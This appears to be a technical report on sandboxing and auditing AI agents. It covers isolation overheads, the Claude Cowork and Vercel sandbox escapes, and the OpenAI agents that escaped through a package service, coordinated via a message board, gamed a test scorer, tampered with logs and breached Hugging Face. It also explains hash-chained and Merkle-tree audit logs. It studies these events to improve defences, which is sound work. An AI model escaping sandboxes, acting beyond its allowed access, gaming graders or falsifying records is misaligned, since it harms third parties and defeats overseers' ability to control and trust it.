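Installing packages and running tests resemble the bad cases, since both open many small files and start many short programs. If a command makes a million system calls and each takes 730 nanoseconds longer, the command takes about 0.7 seconds longer. A model often takes several seconds to write its next command, so the developer would hardly notice the delay.

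This counts only the interception. File and network requests take longer because the Sentry also has to call the host. If a test suite spends a minute on system calls and gVisor makes them take five times as long, the suite runs four minutes longer, which is more time than the model needs to write many replies. Developers with large test suites have good reason to measure the slowdown on their own suites.

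A microVM, by contrast, adds most of its delay at startup. Its guest kernel handles most system calls inside the virtual machine, so a running program usually loses little speed. Startup happens once per session, while the model adds delay at every step, so a start of 125 milliseconds is negligible in a session of a hundred steps that take several seconds each.

A realistic guest with Python, Git and a project's packages takes longer to prepare than a minimal one, but operators can hide much of that delay. Agent Sandbox, for example, can keep a pool of sandboxes running and give one to each new session. Modal advertises that it can create more than a million sandboxes in under a minute, but that figure measures the capacity of its whole service rather than how long one customer waits.

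WebAssembly can start faster than gVisor or Firecracker. The Code, a newsletter for developers, reports startup times under 5 milliseconds for platforms that run WebAssembly or JavaScript inside an existing process. The speed helps most in a service that handles thousands of tiny requests, but it makes almost no difference to an agent if the model then takes several seconds to reply.

Memory matters more for companies that train or host agents. Ten thousand Firecracker monitors at 5 megabytes each would use about 50 gigabytes, and their guests, at half a gigabyte each, would need another 5 terabytes. gVisor can return memory to the host as a program's needs change, whereas operators usually set aside a fixed amount for each virtual machine. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly for its lower start-up and resource overhead.

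Recent studies of agent workloads have focused more on whether programs work than on how fast they run. Tan and colleagues publish no timings for their 74,379 tasks, and Podala Narasimha leaves measuring the overhead of his framework's sandboxes to future work, so the comparison with model delays is an estimate from older figures. It suggests that incompatible programs and awkward file sharing cause a single developer more trouble than sandbox delays do, which matches the complaints in Prasakis's survey.

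### The Claude Cowork escape of July 2026

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Its users may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic ran the agent's code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer instead of relying on approval prompts. The virtual machine used the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. According to Anthropic's May 2026 account, the only folders on the computer that the virtual machine could access were the one the user had chosen and a settings folder.

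In July, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that an agent could get much further on a Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* describes how the agent used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to become root inside the virtual machine. The guest also had a writable connection to the Mac's file system that only root was supposed to use. Through it, the agent could read and change the user's files far outside the chosen folder, including secret keys. The researchers estimated that the problem affected about 500,000 Mac users.

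The guest's kernel and the file-sharing arrangement failed here, but the hypervisor did not. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude Cowork Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agent Break Out of Linux VM* makes the same point and adds that the attack did not exploit macOS.

The shared file system seems to be the more serious mistake. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the kernel flaw a zero-day, meaning one with no fix yet, but also notes that Linux developers had fixed it in mid-June. An updated guest would have stopped this attack. But OpenAI found hundreds of similar Linux flaws later in the year, and one of those might also have worked. If root in the guest can reach all the user's files, their safety depends on the guest's Linux kernel, and the virtual machine protects them little better than a container would.

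Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, according to The Next Web, and the next version of Claude Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default. Local sessions are now limited to existing desktop installations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. On individual plans, only tasks that users started on their own device before 6 October 2026 still run locally.

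In the cloud, each session gets a temporary sandbox with no direct connection to the user's computer. If the agent needs a local file, it must request it from the desktop application, which allows access only to folders the user has connected. This removes the route the researchers used, but the agent processes those files on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's device.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw of October 2026

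Vercel runs a firewall on the host, outside the microVM, so that even code with root access in the guest can't switch it off. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the requested server's name from the unencrypted start of the exchange and compares it with the user's list. It also checks the IP address and filters domain name lookups. The host redirects programs' traffic to the firewall automatically, so unlike the proxy in Claude Code, it works even when a program isn't set up to use it.

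The firewall can also keep keys out of the sandbox, much as Claude Code's proxy does with placeholders. For a server the user has configured, it decrypts the request, adds the key and re-encrypts the request before sending it on. The user can restrict the key to certain kinds of request.

These protections depend on the settings. By default, Vercel lets a sandbox connect to any public address. Users can instead block all traffic or permit only certain destinations. They can also change the rules during a session. The developer could therefore cut off the network once pip has installed the missing package, much as Codex's cloud version does after its setup phase.

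Tuttle wrote in August 2026 that a virtual machine can work perfectly while data leaks through a network path its designers overlooked. One example was a trusted package service that an attacker turns into a relay. That summer Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break its sandbox. It required a live demonstration and set a closing date of 1 September.

In October, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could get an approved server to pass information to one the user had not approved. The sandbox never contacted the second server itself, so the filter registered only permitted traffic. The flaw did not affect the microVM or give the code control of the host. It mattered only to users who had restricted the network, since the default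 setting already let data go anywhere.

AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. Its co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel needed time to work out a fix. He also thought the flaw had existed for a long time. If so, it was probably there throughout the contest, and an unclaimed prize for finding a particular weakness is poor evidence that a sandbox doesn't have it.

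Anthropic had already faced a related problem in Cowork. Its virtual machine could reach Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of approved domains. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials. The company now treats approving a domain as giving permission to use everything that domain offers, including any way of storing or forwarding data.

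Anthropic concluded from such incidents that the software a company builds for itself is often the weakest part. gVisor and the hypervisors had held up across its products, but its own network proxy had failed. In the July case, which came after Anthropic published this conclusion, the hypervisor again held up but Anthropic's file sharing failed. The pattern makes sense because many more people have attacked and repaired gVisor and the major hypervisors than any one company's proxy. An evaluation of Firecracker or gVisor alone would therefore leave out the parts that failed in these cases.

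### What a virtual machine hides from monitoring

Strong isolation can make it harder to keep an audit trail. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to monitor which programs run and which files they open. This software can usually see the processes in a container, because they are processes on the host. When code runs in a virtual machine, the software sees only the virtual machine monitor. Companies that tested Cowork asked Anthropic why their security tools couldn't see inside, and the answer was that the isolation used to contain Claude also blocked the tools.

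gVisor has a milder form of the same problem. Edera points out that monitoring tools that run inside the Linux kernel don't work on the Sentry, since it isn't a Linux kernel. gVisor has a monitoring feature of its own, which can help detect an attack inside the sandbox, but the operator has to set it up separately.

Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs, but acknowledges that reading a log afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring. A monitor inside the guest can record each file the code opens, but code that becomes root may be able to switch the monitor off or alter its records. A monitor is safer on the host, but there it records disk blocks and network packets, from which it is hard to tell that a test read `settings.json`.

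## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes got onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they were allowed to use a package service, and the agents got out through it. As in the Vercel and Cowork cases, the main weakness was outside the isolation mechanism itself. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble by late May, so missing records were not the main problem either.

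### The test and its permitted route

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous security work, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The research model did most of the damage.

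Each agent worked in its own container, with a shell, Python and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Like the agent in the failing-test example, these agents needed packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from the internet and stores copies. OpenAI ran Artifactory inside its own research network. Some other research jobs could also read web pages through a central cache.

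Artifactory therefore had internet access that the containers lacked, and it acted on their requests. Agents with unrelated tasks shared a login to it and could read what other agents had stored there.

The test gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

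### From a missing file to a message board

The first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file to Artifactory was on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave another agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online documents the agent could not reach. The agent tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload that file.

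Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this, since they used the login OpenAI had given them.

By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They generated so much traffic that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

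The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. They had found another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and a new way to leave messages there. Rebuilding Artifactory had deleted the earlier messages but did not affect what the research model had learned. The model had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels.

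METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

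The agents were looking for more than answers. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly explains that some agents had read the test's public paper and code and concluded that a correct flag would not count unless they had also exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so most of the agents already had what they needed, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

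### The breach and the attacks on OpenAI's computers

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined these logins with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of its servers, gained root access on at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that one system manages) in less than 13 hours.

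According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It later recovered records of about 17,600 actions and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about attacks on its research computers. The day before, agents had used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container running Artifactory and take over its host machine. In a separate test the same day, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to become administrators again. The agents eventually had full control of a research cluster and could reach credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. OpenAI says none of this affected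 customer data.

### Which layer failed

On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access in the virtual machine that ran their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then succeeded by going through Artifactory. Breaking out of the container was therefore not enough to reach the internet, and was probably unnecessary, since other agents had reached it through Artifactory the day before.

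The network controls worked as OpenAI had configured them, blocking direct connections and allowing requests to Artifactory. But permission to use Artifactory also let the agents do anything they could make Artifactory do. Anthropic found the same problem when Cowork uploaded a user's files to an approved domain.

A stronger kernel boundary around each agent might have prevented the escapes of 9 July, but it would not have closed the route that package requests take out of the sandbox. An agent in gVisor or a microVM still has to send those requests, and even a kernel with a machine-checked proof passes on requests that its configuration permits.

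On 19 July the kernel under Artifactory's container mattered more. Giving Artifactory its own virtual machine would have put another barrier in the agents' way. An update would have done the same, because the flaw was already weeks old when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, as the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). Neither measure would have dealt with the keys that earlier agents had left behind.

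A safer package service would probably have made the most difference. If Artifactory had held a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection, the agents could not have used it to reach Hugging Face. If each agent had had its own copy, they could not have used it to communicate with each other. But somebody would have had to choose the packages in advance, as with a prebuilt container image.

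### What staff saw, and when

OpenAI's own accounts describe four occasions on which its staff noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
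| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Green writes that an internal team saw an agent posting in late May and did nothing about it, and that OpenAI acted only when Artifactory crashed. OpenAI confirms that the team saw the agent and admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Its account differs mainly in the reason it gives, which is that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That sounds more like a failure to pass on information than a decision to ignore it.

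Green doesn't mention the June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights from the technical report. The alert makes OpenAI's position worse because by then responders had investigated, found the message board and understood that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network, yet the test continued. Eight days later, the people leading the next response apparently did not have that information.

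So OpenAI had fairly detailed traces well before the breach. It could later date many of the agents' actions to the minute, going back to April.

It is less clear how far all the records can be trusted. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze adds that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI acknowledges such attempts but says none of those it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if the agents put false output into a transcript without altering the underlying logs, but then the transcript alone could still mislead an investigator. A tamper-evident trail would help with altered records, though it would not have made anyone stop the test on 27 June.

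The independent investigation can't explain why staff reacted as they did. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May sighting, the June alert and the 19 July attacks. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined how the models behaved, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out.

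A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while tightly restricting access. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. That seems a fair standard for a breach of another company's systems. Without that access, the account of OpenAI's response comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

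### What OpenAI changed

In the first days after the discovery, OpenAI cut off outside network access for its research sandboxes, required each one to run in a microVM, and removed Artifactory from that environment. It also stopped all use of the research model. Cutting off network access and removing Artifactory dealt most directly with the route the agents had used.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring. It already used models to check other models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not been running them on these tests. The monitoring now covers training and testing of its more capable models whenever those models use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test in June, because the responders had confirmed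 that the activity was real.

According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next one may look different.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that another agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Green describes what appears to be the same case, in which the agent reached a remote chatbot through the system that looks up domain names, and OpenAI paused further training of the model. Like the package service, name lookup is a supporting service that is easy to overlook when cutting off a network.

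OpenAI announced in October that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. It cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

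OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been isolated. These were the same kinds of failure as in the summer, but this test was designed to find them. In August, OpenAI had said it was investing in automation so that its models could run such tests continuously.

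The central halt, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) how it works:

1. A monitor or a member of staff decides to stop a job, and Control Room receives the job's identifier.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
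3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one again. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests until Control Room is working again. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs.

This would have shortened the two and a half hours in September only if the decision to stop the agent had come sooner, whether from a person or an automatic monitor. In June, the entire delay was in making the decision. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a program that its agent has already started on another computer.

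The remaining change concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines. A safety case could become part of an assurance evaluation if independent assessors checked it, but one reviewed only by the developer is closer to an explanation of why the developer trusts its own sandbox.

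### Incidents at Anthropic and other organisations

Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The motive resembles that of OpenAI's agents, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one company's models or one badly chosen package service. METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst.

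Outside testers had trouble with OpenAI's models that same July. According to OpenAI, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation on 28 July, stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI itself had put off the same step for weeks. At Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them, so they didn't need to find an unknown flaw to get online.

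### Whether sandboxing can be enough

Green asks whether sandboxing can contain agents like these at all. One reason for doubt is that capable models keep finding ways out of their sandboxes. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that an ordinary virtual machine won't work, citing the escapes by GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's own tests in October support this, even though the virtual machines in those tests had been hardened.

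Green raises a problem that a perfect virtual machine would not solve. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. If people's personal agents did the same through email, chat and shared documents, the result could be a worm, a message that takes over one agent, which then passes it to the next.

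OpenAI's records contain an example of that influence. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. A properly working sandbox could have let all of these messages through.

However, the breach was a poor test of what sandboxing can do. The agents could exploit a service with internet access, a shared login and, by July, an unpatched kernel, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning. Some of the stronger boundaries held. The network controls blocked the agent that had gained root access on 9 July. Agents also took over an application that a Modal customer had left open to the public and gained root access inside its container, but Modal says its platform's isolation was not compromised. That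 isolation protected Modal and presumably its other customers, but it did not protect Hugging Face because the agents could still send traffic out from the container.

Anthropic makes a more general case for containment. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a failure could do more damage as agents get more access. Even an imperfect sandbox limits that damage, so sandboxes are still worth using although some agents escape them.

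Both sides may be right about different agents. A company that trains or tests a model can cut off network access, give each agent its own packages and accept that some tasks will fail. That won't stop every escape, but it removes the kind of channel that mattered most in July. A personal agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its owner can't close that channel without making the agent useless. Safety for such an agent depends much more on how it treats what it reads and on checks of its actions before it takes them.

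OpenAI has some evidence that such measures help. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and framework from its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it was tested on. But these results come from replaying a known incident, and a 100-fold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs thousands of agents at once.

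## Tamper-evident records of what an agent did

After an agent causes damage, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, on whose authority, with what input and with what effect. A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed an entry since the recorder wrote it, but not that the entries were true or that none are missing. Whether the log is accurate and complete depends mostly on where the recorder runs. Wei found tamper-evident logs in only about 5 percent of agent projects.

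### Three ways to log the failing test

Suppose the developer sees the test pass, then learns a week later that a stranger has used the secret key. A basic text log might contain the line `14:02 ran pip install, exit 0`. This line shows the command and a rough result, but not which agent ran it, who the agent was working for, or which version of the package was installed.

A structured log records each detail of an agent's action in a separate field. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a sample entry for an agent that sends email, with fields for the agent's version, the user, the tool, the exact arguments, the permission the agent relied on and the time. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds the session, the step of the agent's plan that led to the call, and the policy decision that allowed it.

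Even a structured entry for `pip install` leaves out what the installation script did, so the recorder has to see files and connections as well. Suppose that it does, and the log has five entries:

1. The agent runs `pytest`, which fails because a package is missing.
2. The agent runs `pip install`.
3. The installation script opens the file with the secret key.
4. The script connects to an unknown address.
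5. The agent runs `pytest`, which passes.

If the log is an ordinary file, anyone who can write to it can replace the key's file name in entry 3 with `settings.json`, and the log will look as orderly as before. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this edit, but it lets other people detect it.

### The hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes that are 32 bytes long. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

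A hash chain computes a hash for each entry from that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. So h₃ depends on entry 3 directly and, through h₂, on entries 1 and 2.

To check the log, an auditor starts from h₀, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one. The table shows what happens if an intruder alters entry 3 and then tries to cover it up.

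| What the intruder changes | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Entry 3 only | The stored h₃ does not match the new entry |
| Entry 3 and h₃ | Entry 3 passes, but the stored h₄ does not match, because the recorder computed it from the old h₃ |
| Entry 3, h₃ and h₄ | The stored h₅ does not match |
| Entry 3 and all of h₃, h₄ and h₅ | No mismatch inside the log, but h₅ differs from what it was before |

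The complete cover-up takes only three hash computations, which a computer does almost instantly. The auditor can detect it only by comparing the new h₅ with a copy of the old one that the intruder could not reach. The auditor also needs that copy to detect the deletion of entry 5, since the first four entries still form a valid chain.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a working version in a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine. The system also puts a sequence number into each hash, so its checker can report whether the first break is a missing row, a wrong link to the previous row or a changed row.

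### The Merkle tree

A hash chain is awkward when an outsider needs to check only one entry. If a customer has a copy of h₅ and wants proof of entry 3, the developer has to supply h₂ and entries 3, 4 and 5. To prove an early entry in a log of a million entries, the developer has to hand over almost the whole log, including many entries that don't concern the customer.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For the first four entries of the example, it works as follows:

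1. Hash each entry separately to get a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄.
2. Combine neighbours: b₁ = H(a₁ || a₂) and b₂ = H(a₃ || a₄).
3. Combine the results to get a single hash, the root: r = H(b₁ || b₂).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer supplies the entry along with a₄ and b₁. The customer hashes the entry to get a₃, combines a₃ with a₄ to get b₂, and combines b₁ with b₂ to get the root. If this root matches the customer's trusted copy, the entry is genuine. The customer doesn't see any other entry during this check.

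The proof took two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Proofs stay small even when logs of this kind are very large. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for agents' actions, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. The proof's 27 hashes of 32 bytes each would take only 864 bytes, so the figure presumably includes other data.

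The method has also long been used outside AI. Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Someone who kept yesterday's root can get a short proof that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries. The log's operator could not produce this proof after changing any of those entries.

### What an intact log leaves open

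Both structures depend on someone else holding the latest hash or root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator of an agent also runs its log, auditors still have to trust the operator. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash regularly to an outside timestamping service, a public log or storage that does not allow overwriting. An operator who sends it once an hour can still rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed.

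Signing the entries shows which key was used, but an intruder who steals the key can rebuild the chain and sign it. Signing an old log doesn't help much either, because someone may have altered it before it was signed.

Events the recorder never wrote down are a harder problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, protects the events that reach it but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

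Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three external emails with attachments in March, and every hash is correct. The mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, recorded four. The agent's log can't show whether the agent sent the extra email by an unlogged route, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

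Zhao also proves a general version of the point. Suppose the firm claims that a person approved every email. If the agent sent an unapproved email and did not log it, the log could be exactly the same as if the claim were true. Any check that reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it can never safely confirm the claim. Hashes and signatures do not help, because they cover only the entries the agent submitted.

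An auditor with a complete list of approvals can refute the claim that an agent sent only approved emails by finding one that wasn't approved. Confirming the claim is harder because the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown every email.

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't establish that an action was right. In Zhao's example, the agent sent a document to a press address after the user clicked to confirm in the chat window. The firm's policy required a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment through a separate server, and that server had no such approval. The email therefore broke the policy, but a looser policy would have permitted it on the same records. The records also can't show what the user understood when clicking.

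The log must also contain the fields that the policy refers to. If a company lets agents install only reviewed package versions, and the log omits the version, nobody can tell whether the agent complied. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, show that a single missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains.

### Why the recorder must run outside the sandbox

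If a recorder runs inside the sandbox, code that gains root there can tamper with it, just as it could with a monitor inside a virtual machine. The code can also rebuild the hash chain and use any signing key it finds. An auditor can still check earlier entries against hashes that the recorder sent elsewhere before the takeover, but can't rely on anything the recorder wrote afterward.

Moving the log to a framework outside the sandbox protects it from the malicious package, but the auditor then has to trust the framework. Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain adds in that situation. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, an open-source coding agent, and made Aider write false records. The agent left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, since nobody had changed the entries after Aider wrote them.

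Frameworks also lose information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research framework, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections like this left gaps in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps because their sandbox kept a ledger, a second record that the framework could not write to. It works like this:

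1. A proxy between the framework and the model records every request and reply. The framework has no other route to the network.
2. A separate recorder notes each program that starts and each file that changes.
3. The ledger links its rows in a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. After the run, a script compares the ledger with the framework's log. Anything only in the ledger is an omission, and anything only in the log is an invention or an alteration.

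The researchers then altered copies of records from runs with GPT-5.5. They had fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The script caught 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 original records. It also found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of the originals.

A framework could try to defeat this by giving the model the same false output that it writes in the log. In another experiment, software changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic also contained the false result. But the ledger also contained the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

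These are strong results for a simple mechanism, though the tests covered only five frameworks and runs of at most seven minutes. The design also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. That check covers only model calls and requires the model's provider to keep copies.

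This ledger might still miss the theft in the failing-test example, because it records which files change, and reading a key doesn't change any. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a recorder that could probably detect the theft. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, to monitor system calls and the agent's encrypted traffic. But code that takes over the kernel could turn off such a recorder, and a recorder on the host can't easily observe what happens inside a virtual machine.

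### Auditable Agents

Nian and colleagues break auditability into five dimensions. The table applies each one to the failing test.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a call to the shell but not the command |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt |
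| Policy checkability | Can the auditor tell whether the action followed the rules? | It omits the package's version |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that ran the command but not the person or agent that assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the file can edit it |

*Auditable Agents* treats all five as necessary and rates integrity on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale measures protection against later changes, so it can overrate a log that a framework writes about itself. Aider's false records, for example, would have reached the second-highest step. Zhao, a co-author of the paper, later made an independent record a separate condition.

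To estimate how far current software falls short, Nian and colleagues ran their scanner, Agent Audit, on the source code of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

They caution that these are security measurements and don't directly measure auditability. They argue that the two are linked because a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce evidence an auditor can trust. The link seems fairly loose, since a shell tool has to accept almost any command, but a recorder outside the sandbox could still log each one accurately.

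The number may be too high even as a count of security flaws. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings, and an automatic review dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

The study's speed measurements are more useful. Aegis, another tool by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Ninety-five percent of calls took at most 14.7 milliseconds longer, and 99 percent took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. A session of a hundred calls would take a little under a second longer in total, while the model may need that long or much longer for a single reply.

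In the same tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. But it records tool calls, so it would miss what the installation script did. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools, and that they have not yet fully audited a working system.

### Storage, private data and reviewers' time

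If tamper evidence is this fast, speed is probably not what keeps developers from using it. A million 32-byte hashes also take only 32 megabytes. The content of the entries takes far more, and keeping a second record roughly doubles that space. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, but in practice it took 2.78 times because two frameworks rewrote their whole log file at every step and the ledger kept every version.

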